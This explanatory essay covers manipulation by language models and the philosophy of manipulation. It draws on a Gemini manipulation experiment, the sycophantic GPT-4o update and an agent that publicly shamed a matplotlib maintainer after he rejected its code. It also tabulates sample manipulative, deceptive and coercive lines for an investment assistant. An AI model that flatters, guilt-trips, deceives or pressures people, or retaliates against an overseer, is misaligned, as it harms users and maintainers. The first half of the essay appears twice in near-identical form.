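# Manipulation by Large Language Models: What It Is and Whether It Works

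## What does it mean for a language model to influence someone in pursuit of a goal?

Large language models are programs that generate text. Developers train them on huge amounts of writing, then train them further to answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks. People ask chatbots built on these models about money, health and politics, and the answers can change what people believe and do. Much of this influence is ordinary and welcome, such as a clear explanation that corrects a mistake. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition and AI researchers have proposed several of their own.

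A model can change someone's mind by accident, for example by repeating an outdated statistic. The cases are harder when the model has a goal, meaning an outcome its behaviour is directed at, whether or not the model is conscious or desires anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses "intent" similarly, for a system whose behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, and makes no claim about whether the system has a mind.

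### Where a model's goal comes from

The simplest source of a goal is an instruction. A company that deploys a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the conversation starts and users normally don't see. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. Some participants thought they were testing an investment platform, but the researchers had instructed the model to get them to put more of a hypothetical sum into one of two funds. One version of the prompt also included instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other instead included instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

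A goal can also come from training, without any such instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring process rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. Carroll and colleagues say informally that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. The incentive can exist without anyone intending it, and a model may never act on it because it had too little training or lacks the ability.

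OpenAI ran into this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. It suspected that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so the ratings are probably only part of the explanation. Still, users can favour agreeable answers, and training on their ratings rewards a model for giving them.

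The third source is a task. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps with little supervision. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human who understands the code be involved. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

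The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said its assignment was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator denied ordering the attack, but the agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", along with a crudely worded rule against being unpleasant. In his follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The case illustrates a task-derived goal only if the agent acted without direction.

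If it is right, influence played a different role here than in the fund experiment. Akbulut and colleagues told their model to change people's minds, whereas the coding agent's task was to get code fixed, and changing Shambaugh's mind was at most a means to that. An operator who sets such a task may never have thought about influencing anyone.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

In a hypothetical example, an investment site offers two funds, with descriptions taken from Akbulut and colleagues' experiment. A $1,000 investment in the Global Market Fund, which holds 500 large, established companies, might gain $80 in a good year and lose $20 in a bad one. The same investment in the Future Innovation Fund, which holds young technology companies, might gain or lose $250 or more. The site's operator has written a prompt directing its assistant to get users to invest in the Future Innovation Fund,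 which the assistant could do in several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the assistant might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion (the broad category) | Any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour | "I'd put more of your money in the Future Innovation Fund." |
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can inspect and reject | "It could gain 25% in a good year or lose 25% in a bad one. You won't need this money for 20 years, so you can afford to risk some bad years." |
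| Nudging | A change in how the options appear that leaves them all open | "I've set the slider to 70% Future Innovation Fund. You can move it." |
| Manipulation | Influence that gets round or degrades the person's reasoning | "A parent who really cared about their children's future wouldn't play it safe." |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | "The Future Innovation Fund has never had a losing year." |
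| Coercion | Removing options, or threatening to | "Move your money into it today or I'll freeze your account." |

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use "persuasion" to include rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two, with deception as a special case of manipulation. They exclude coercion because a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. Some writers count threats as persuasion, and others use the word only for rational persuasion, so two papers on "AI persuasion" may be about different things.

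The line about the caring parent makes no false claim about either fund, so manipulation must include more than deception. The line works through guilt, and the guilt is baseless because choosing a steady fund doesn't wrong one's children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips among ten everyday manipulative tactics, but adds that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. So the wording of a message is not always enough to tell whether it is manipulative.

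True statements can mislead too. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who deliberately keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. The assistant could do something similar by mentioning the 25% gain but not the 25% loss. Everything in that message would be true, but the user would still come away with the wrong idea of the fund.

According to Carroll and colleagues, coercion differs from manipulation because it leaves a person's capacity to decide intact and narrows their acceptable choices to one. A user who gives in to a threat to freeze their account may be reasoning perfectly well, because the threat has made every other option worse.

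Nudges are the hardest to classify, and philosophers have not agreed on which ones manipulate. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures describe the same risk. Defenders of nudging point out that a doctor has to phrase the number somehow, just as the assistant's slider has to start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. A slider set to 70% because the operator profits from it looks worse than one set there because the allocation suits most users, even though the user sees the same screen.

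Real conversations also mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. An assistant could likewise describe both funds honestly and then add the remark about caring parents. If the user switches funds, the switch alone does not show which message caused it.

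### Trying, succeeding and serving the goal

Headlines about manipulative AI tend to conflate three questions. The first is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which researchers call its propensity. The second is whether its influence changes what people believe or do, which they call efficacy. The third is whether that change brings about the outcome the model's behaviour was directed at.

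To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They did this only in the public policy part of their experiment, where the model argued for or against measures such as live facial recognition. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the prompt told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when the prompt gave only the goal. A second language model identified the cues, with an accuracy of about 95% on clear examples and 57% on a set chosen to be difficult. The gap between the two prompts is wide enough that I would trust its direction, but I am less confident in the exact percentages.

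## What does it mean for a language model to influence someone in pursuit of a goal?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Developers train them on huge amounts of writing, then train them further to answer questions, hold conversations and carry out tasks. People ask chatbots built on these models about money, health and politics, and the answers can change what they believe and do. Much of this influence is ordinary and welcome, such as when a clear explanation corrects a mistake. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition and AI researchers have proposed several of their own.

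A model can change someone's mind by accident, for example by repeating an outdated statistic. The harder cases are when the model has a goal, meaning an outcome that its behaviour is directed at. "Goal" here doesn't imply consciousness or desire. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly uses "intent" for a system whose behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, without taking a position on whether the system has a mind.

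### Where a model's goal comes from

The simplest source of a goal is an instruction. A company that deploys a chatbot usually writes a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that users normally do not see. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used system prompts to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal. For some participants, who thought they were testing an investment platform, the goal was to get them to put more of a hypothetical sum into one of two funds. One version of the prompt also included instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. The other left these out and instructed the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

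A goal can also come from training, without any such instruction. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring process rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. Carroll and colleagues say informally that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward a system receives in training. The incentive can exist without anyone intending it, and a model may never act on it, because it had too little training or lacks the ability.

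In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. It suspected that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, so the ratings are probably only part of the explanation. Still, users can favour agreeable answers, and training on their ratings rewards a model for giving them.

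The third source is a task. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through many steps with little supervision. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh interprets the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

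The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and said its assignment was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator denied ordering the attack, but the agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", along with a coarsely worded rule against being unpleasant. In a follow-up, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The case illustrates a goal that came from a task only if the agent acted without direction.

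If it is right, influence played a different role here than in the fund experiment, where the prompt told the model to change people's minds. The coding agent's task was to get code fixed, and changing the maintainer's mind was at most a means to that. An operator who sets such a task may never have thought about influencing anyone.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

For example, an investment site might offer two funds (described here as in the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues). The Global Market Fund holds 500 large, established companies. A $1,000 investment in it might gain $80 in a good year and lose $20 in a bad one. The Future Innovation Fund holds young technology companies, and the same investment might gain or lose $250 or more. The site's operator has instructed its assistant, in a prompt, to get users to invest in the Future Innovation Fund. The assistant could do this in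 several ways.

| Kind of influence | How it works | What the assistant might write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion (the broad category) | Any communication meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour | "I'd put more of your money in the Future Innovation Fund." |
| Rational persuasion | Relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can inspect and reject | "It could gain 25% in a good year or lose 25% in a bad one. You won't need this money for 20 years, so you can afford to risk some bad years." |
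| Nudging | A change in how the options appear that leaves them all open | "I've set the slider to 70% Future Innovation Fund. You can move it." |
| Manipulation | Influence that gets round or degrades the person's reasoning | "A parent who really cared about their children's future wouldn't play it safe." |
| Deception | Deliberately causing a false belief | "The Future Innovation Fund has never had a losing year." |
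| Coercion | Removing options, or threatening to | "Move your money into it today or I'll freeze your account." |

Some of these categories contain others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly to include rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two, and treats deception as a kind of manipulation. It excludes coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. Some writers count threats as persuasion, and others use the word only for rational persuasion, so two papers on "AI persuasion" may be about different things.

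The line about the caring parent makes no false claim about either fund, so manipulation has to include more than deception. The line works through guilt, which is baseless here because choosing a steady fund doesn't wrong anyone's children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips among ten everyday manipulative tactics, but adds that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. So the wording of a message is not always enough to tell whether it is manipulative.

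True statements can mislead too. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane and does so by mentioning real recent crashes. Similarly, the assistant could mention the 25% gain and leave out the 25% loss. Nothing in the message would be false, but the user would still get the wrong idea of the fund.

Coercion differs from manipulation in how it affects a person's thinking. Carroll and colleagues adopt the view that coercion leaves a person's ability to decide intact but reduces their acceptable choices to one. For example, a user who gives in to a threat to freeze their account may be reasoning well, because the threat has made every other option worse.

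Nudges are the hardest to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of people survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that a doctor has to phrase the number somehow, just as the assistant's slider has to start somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Setting the slider to 70% because the operator profits from it looks worse than doing so because the allocation suits most users, even though the user sees the same screen.

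Real conversations also mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body. An assistant could likewise describe both funds honestly and then add the remark about caring parents. If the user switches funds, we can't tell from the switch alone which message caused it.

### Trying, succeeding and serving the goal

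Three questions are easily confused. The first is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which researchers call its propensity. The second is whether its influence changes what people believe or do, which they call efficacy. The third is whether that change brings about the outcome the model's behaviour was directed at.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues in the model's responses, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. They did this only in the public policy part of their experiment, where the model argued for or against measures such as police use of live facial recognition. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was prompted to use such cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. A second language model identified the cues, with an accuracy of about 95% on clear examples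 and 57% on a set chosen to be difficult, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between them.

Despite that gap, the researchers found no significant difference in efficacy between the two versions of the model. Both changed more minds about public policy than one-sided written material did. People moved less towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and it could arise if the model used those appeals more with people who were already resisting. The team calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative arguments can produce the changes it records.

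The matplotlib episode looks like an attempt that failed: Shambaugh calls the attack on him "ineffectual". People can also act without advancing the model's goal. Participants in the fund experiment could stake a small cash bonus on their own final allocation, whichever fund it favoured. About 62% did so after talking to the model with the more manipulative prompt, against 52% of the comparison group. But someone who resisted a pitch for the risky fund and then staked the bonus on the steady one would still count as having acted.

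### How researchers measure an effect

A person who chats with an assistant and then moves their money might have moved it anyway after a few more minutes of thought. Researchers therefore assign people at random to an AI group or a control group and compare the two. The measured effect depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read cards whose arguments favoured one option, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Comparison with a control group that read nothing would probably make the model look more powerful.

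In many studies, participants answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the AI group raises its average share in the Future Innovation Fund from 40% to 52%, and the control group raises its share from 40% to 44%. The effect is 12 minus 4, or 8 percentage points. An average effect of 8 points can mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved 80 points.

Other studies use other scales, so to compare results, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an effect of 8 points is 0.4 standard deviations. In a group whose answers spread half as widely, the same 8 points is 0.8 standard deviations. A larger number can therefore result from a group whose answers were more alike rather than from stronger persuasion.

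For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone switched funds, many papers report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Say 20% of the control group act and 33% of the AI group act:

- Control group: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- AI group: 0.33 / 0.67 ≈ 0.49
- Odds ratio: 0.49 / 0.25 ≈ 2

It is tempting to read this as "twice as likely", but 33% is only 1.65 times 20%. The difference is 13 percentage points.

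The fund experiment gives a real case. Among people who started out favouring the other fund, 327 of 502 switched to the promoted one after talking to the model with the more manipulative prompt, or 65%. In the control group 153 of 435 did, or 35%. The odds ratio is 3.44, yet switching was less than twice as common. (The model promoted the stable fund to some people and the risky fund to others, and these figures pool them, so they do not show how easily it talks people into risk.)

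An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means the AI group acted less often. Researchers usually add a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For the fund result, the interval runs from 2.63 to 4.51. In a parallel task about health supplements, the model with the milder prompt had an odds ratio of 0.79 for changing people's preference, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.02. That interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect.

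The same odds ratio can also describe very different changes in behaviour. With an odds ratio of 2, if 1% of the control group act, about 2% of the AI group do. If half of the control group act, about 67% of the AI group do, a difference of 17 percentage points.

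## How have philosophers defined manipulation?

An odds ratio can show that a conversation changed people's choices, but not whether it manipulated them. That depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have proposed many definitions but haven't agreed on one. They mostly test definitions against cases. A definition has a problem if it excludes a clear case of manipulation, such as a guilt trip, or includes something harmless, such as wearing a suit to a job interview.

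They also disagree about intentions. If manipulating someone requires intending to, then a system with no intentions can't do it, whatever effect it has on its users. (People could still use the system to manipulate each other.)

### Getting past a person's reason

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. This explains why subliminal advertising, as people imagine it, would clearly be manipulation: an advertiser flashes "Drink Coke" on a screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys Coke without thinking about it. But hardly anything else works like this. Someone who gives in to a friend's sulking has thought about the sulking and decided to avoid it. If "bypassing" means leaving reason out altogether, the definition excludes all ten everyday tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including guilt trips.

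Joseph Raz's definition is looser. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could mean that manipulation brings something non-rational into the decision. Guilt trips now count, but so do many things that look innocent. Graphic warnings about smoking influence people who already know the risks. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how they would feel in someone else's place. Wearing a suit to a job interview can impress the interviewer, though it is poor evidence of what the candidate is usually like.

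The natural reply is that emotions can be reasonable. Fear is a sensible response to lung cancer, so a picture that provokes it may help a smoker think. That seems right, but the definition then needs some other idea to separate manipulative appeals to emotion from acceptable ones, which it was supposed to do by itself.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case from Moti Gorin that is a problem for both versions. James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. He knows that Jacques thinks life would be meaningless without God, so he gives Jacques rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques follows the arguments, accepts the conclusion and kills himself, as James had hoped. If James manipulated him, as Gorin believes, then one can manipulate someone while offering only good reasons.

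Massimo Renzo's account (2025) allows for this. Renzo thinks manipulators make use of a person's reason by intentionally interfering with the person's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. But it is unclear whether the reasons that matter are the ones a person believes they have or the ones they actually have. Jacques drew the right conclusion from what he believed, though he presumably had plenty to live for. Renzo's definition covers his case only if the reasons he actually had count, and the same question arises for other definitions based on responding to reasons.

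Renzo's definition requires an intention. The literal version and Raz's definition do not, because they describe how the influence works on the person, so a machine could in principle meet them.

### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle extended the idea of deception from beliefs to other states of mind. Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make their states of mind fall short of these ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, when someone dwells on a detail that matters little to the choice.

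His definition fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs about Desdemona and makes him excessively jealous. It also covers the investment assistant's remark about caring parents, because unwarranted guilt is a faulty emotion.

Philosophers disagree about whose ideals matter. Suppose a man who sincerely believes in ghosts frightens a friend out of buying an old house. The fear is unfounded, but he thinks it fits the danger. By Noggle's 1996 definition he has not manipulated her, because he was trying to give her an emotion he considered appropriate. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the fear is faulty whatever the man believes. Noggle's definition requires a manipulator to have a view about what the other person ought to feel and to aim at something worse, so a machine with no such view could not manipulate anyone.

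Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps the idea of falling short of ideals but adds self-interest. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically aren't in their interest, or probably aren't in the present context. This makes it easier to exclude white lies. A husband who believes his wife's white lie that he looks good has a false belief, but it usually does him no harm. Barnhill's definition doesn't mention the influencer's intentions.

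Barnhill's definition has more trouble with manipulation that is meant kindly. The encyclopedia describes a woman who has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into staying away. The result is good for her, but it still looks like manipulation. Barnhill's best reply relies on the word "typically" in her definition. Tactics such as making people doubt their own judgment usually work against them, even if the result was good this time.

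The word "directly" in Barnhill's definition is also open to objection. In a case from Joel Rudinow (1978), a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist does not believe him, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. He seems to have manipulated both of them, yet he influenced only the officer's beliefs. Barnhill could reply that he only arranged the psychiatrist's situation, and that people use the word "manipulation" for two different things.

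The view that manipulation is trickery has a bigger gap, because it leaves out manipulation by pressure. "If you go to that party, I'll sulk all week" may be perfectly true, and the listener may be right to dread the sulking, so no one has a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) described a similar case in medicine. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with her, though he isn't convinced he needs it. They placed such cases between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts so much that resisting is overwhelmingly difficult.

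Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) drew a more exact line between manipulation and coercion. Pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. Weaker influence becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly intends to get the other person's agreement through calculated pressure rather than to convince them in good faith.

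Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, since a conjuror's misdirection involves none. Most of these writers accept this and say only that pressure is one way to manipulate. But some pressure may not be manipulative. Someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop is applying pressure, but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone. Rudinow argues that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will make it hard to resist. On his final definition, a manipulator tries to influence someone by deception or by playing on such a weakness.

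Rudinow's either-or definition covers most of the cases so far, but a definition made of two unrelated parts doesn't explain why people use one word for both. The philosopher Michael Klenk, writing in Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), adds a practical objection to definitions that list several features, since a fix for one may not help with the others. If a company announced that its app sends guilt-inducing reminders, for instance, it would no longer be hiding anything, but the reminders would still work through guilt.

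In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to find what trickery and pressure have in common. He defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief or emotion. In pressure, it is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. A parent who thinks a new phone is a bad idea but buys one to stop a teenager's nagging makes this second kind of mistake. Noggle does not include intention in this definition, although he earlier described manipulation as an attempt.

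In the encyclopedia, Noggle leaves open whether his claim about akrasia will convince people and cites criticism by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. One reason for doubt is that a tired parent could reasonably decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone. That parent has made no mistake, yet the teenager still seems manipulative. Noggle could answer that the parent is then weighing the nagging like any other drawback, so the case is closer to hard bargaining. He and Cohen continued the argument in a 2026 debate in the Journal of Practical Ethics.

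### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Coercion typically depends on transparency, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Manipulation* (2025). A robber, for example, needs the victim to know about the gun. Rational persuasion is open too, since an argument works only on someone who can follow it. This suggests a simple way to separate manipulation from both, which is to define it as hidden influence.

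Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. They count influence as hidden if the person isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The second condition excludes influence that a person overlooks but could notice with a little attention.

Their definition fits misdirection and gaslighting, as well as the way a surgeon words the odds, since patients may not know that the wording affected their decision. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people can't reflect critically on an influence they don't know about.

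The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. Sunstein imagines a father who wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. The father points out that he raised the child, that it wasn't always fun, and that he may not live much longer. The child would almost certainly notice what he is doing. Nagging and peer pressure are just as obvious, and so are some website designs, such as subscriptions that take one click to start but are hard to cancel. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues took the title of their 2021 study of such designs from a user's complaint, "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

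Some philosophers respond that the intention is what has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not the teenager who openly nags for a phone. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure the intention and make it deniable, but the teenager has no need for deniability either.

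A better reply draws on an early definition by Alan Ware (1981), in which the manipulated person lacks knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing them. The adult child may notice the guilt trip without realising how much of the guilt the father is causing. The guilt trip would then be partly hidden, as many probably are. But this reply doesn't cover a child who says "you're guilt-tripping me", understands exactly how it works, and books the flight anyway.

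So secrecy seems to help many manipulators without being essential to manipulation. Defining manipulation as secret would also have the odd consequence that a company could stop manipulating its customers just by telling them what it was doing, even if the tactic still worked as well.

The hidden-influence view may or may not require an intention, depending on how one reads it. Cardiff University's article groups it with theories that require one. But the view's awareness condition concerns only the person being influenced, so someone could keep that condition and drop the intention.

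### Does anyone have to intend it?

A designer can use an A/B test to improve a sign-up page. Software shows visitors one of two versions at random and records which gets more sign-ups. Harry Brignull, who studies manipulative interfaces, describes how companies can automate the process so that the winning version goes live without human review. Klenk points out that this version may contain a dark pattern, meaning a design that exploits users, for instance by making the free option hard to find. The designer only wanted a good page and the software had no intentions, yet many people would call the result manipulative.

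When a test selects a page that harms users, a philosopher who thinks manipulation requires an intention can say that the users were harmed but not manipulated, just as someone can break a leg on a wet floor without being assaulted. This view is consistent, but it treats two identical pages differently because a person chose one and a test selected the other, even though users are no better off with the second. Others say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like", but neither description explains what the resemblance consists of.

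The strongest reply is Marcia Baron's argument that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how. The designer wanted sign-ups and didn't check how the software got them, so the designer is arguably a manipulator. Baron also thinks people can have this aim without being aware of it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. In Manne's telling, the presents are meant to make the relatives feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Baron's reply works less well if the designer took every reasonable precaution and the software still found an exploitative page.

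Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a particular goal but whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. This definition does not require intention, because "aimed" can refer to a function. A nine-step cancellation process, for example, has the function of keeping subscribers, whether or not anyone at the company ever described it that way.

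The second half of the definition concerns why the influencer chose these means. Klenk's example is YouTube's system for suggesting the next video, which selects whatever keeps people watching. If it suggests an extremist video, it does so because such videos hold attention, not because the viewer has a good reason to see one. Similarly, the automated A/B test keeps a page because visitors signed up.

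Klenk used to call this feature carelessness, but found that the word suggested laziness. Manipulators may plan very carefully while being indifferent to whether their methods show people reasons. For example, a fraudster who writes a fake message from a child in distress wants the parent's money. He doesn't especially care about deceiving the parent, and would use the truth if it worked better.

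Klenk's view implies that even rational arguments can be manipulative. Gorin describes a politician who gives voters such arguments only because she expects them to win her the election. On Klenk's account she is manipulating the voters, although a sincere politician who gave the same speech would not be. That may sound wrong, since the voters hear the same reasons either way. The best defence is that other concepts also depend on the speaker's state of mind. A false statement, for example, is a lie rather than an honest mistake only if the speaker knows it is false.

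A more serious worry is that the definition covers too much. Someone who tells jokes to cheer up a grieving friend chooses them because they are funny, and the jokes probably reveal no reasons for anything. Klenk acknowledges the risk of covering too much, especially for AI systems that generate text. He suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have chosen if they had set out to reveal reasons. The comparison gives a sensible result for a sales pitch, but it is hard to say what the alternative to the jokes would be. He also accepts that he needs to explain "revealing reasons" in more detail.

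### Managing without a single definition

Sunstein doubts that any one definition covers everything people call manipulation. He offers two quite different ones in his book and says there are others. He also separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong. A doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk, and Sunstein thinks we should be able to call that manipulation before deciding whether the doctor did anything wrong.

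His aims are partly legal. He proposes a right not to be manipulated and argues that an approximate definition is enough for it, as long as it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. Laws against negligence and harassment also rely on terms with unclear boundaries, and courts still manage to apply them. That is one reply to the possible objection that an approximate definition leaves the hard cases unsettled, when those are the ones that end up in court.

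Cohen argues in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) that no set of conditions can capture manipulation, because cases only resemble one another to a greater or lesser degree. In his view, they are united by the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits an influence better the more it has of features such as an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way, getting into the person's head, exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, unwanted effects on them, and departure from what people would expect in the situation. Since intention is only one of these features, its absence would count against calling a machine manipulative but would not rule it out.

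Cohen also disagrees with the common view that manipulation is at least presumptively wrong. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he thinks social life depends on such acts. But people usually call something manipulative to criticise it, so a definition that includes so many kind acts may not capture what they mean by the word. Cohen replies that manipulation has a bad reputation because people think of its most extreme examples. He may be right, but his definition still leaves us without a separate word for the objectionable kind.

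### Four cases

Sunstein opens his book with eight cases and asks which are manipulative. The table uses three of them and adds a fourth:

- **Guilt trip:** the father in California asks his adult child to visit.
- **Selective facts:** a property company gets tenants to focus on the monthly rent, which it states correctly, and away from very high costs for electricity, water and repairs.
- **Default:** a city has its utilities supply clean energy to everyone who doesn't opt out to save money.
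- **Flattery:** a colleague who found your talk mediocre calls it brilliant, then asks you to cover a weekend shift.

Although the verdicts follow from the definitions, the philosophers might dispute some of them. The table omits Sunstein because he does not rely on a single definition. The verdicts differ most on the default, where several depend on facts about the city or its customers.

| Account | Must someone intend it? | Guilt trip | Selective facts | Default | Flattery |
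| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason, read literally | No | No | No | Yes, for customers who never think about it | No |
| Non-rational influence (Raz) | No | Yes | Unclear: the rent is a real reason, but the emphasis distorts the choice | Yes, if it works through inertia | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Yes, if he wants the child to feel more guilt than he thinks is fitting | Yes | No, if the city only wants people to choose what it thinks best | Yes |
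| Trickery against self-interest (Barnhill) | Not mentioned | Yes, if the guilt is excessive and such guilt usually costs people | Yes | Unclear: customers pay more but may value clean air | Yes, if such flattery usually costs people |
| Pressure short of coercion | Yes for Kligman and Culver | Yes | No | No, if opting out is easy | Slightly, if you feel you owe a favour |
| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Not mentioned | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or the child goes against their own judgment | Yes | Only if customers stay by mistake | Yes |
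| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Usually, though the awareness condition doesn't need it | No | Yes, unless tenants could easily find the other costs | No, if the utility tells customers clearly | Yes, if you can't easily tell that the praise is false |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | No, a function is enough | Yes, if he chose the words because they work | Yes | Yes, if the city chose it only because people rarely opt out | Yes |
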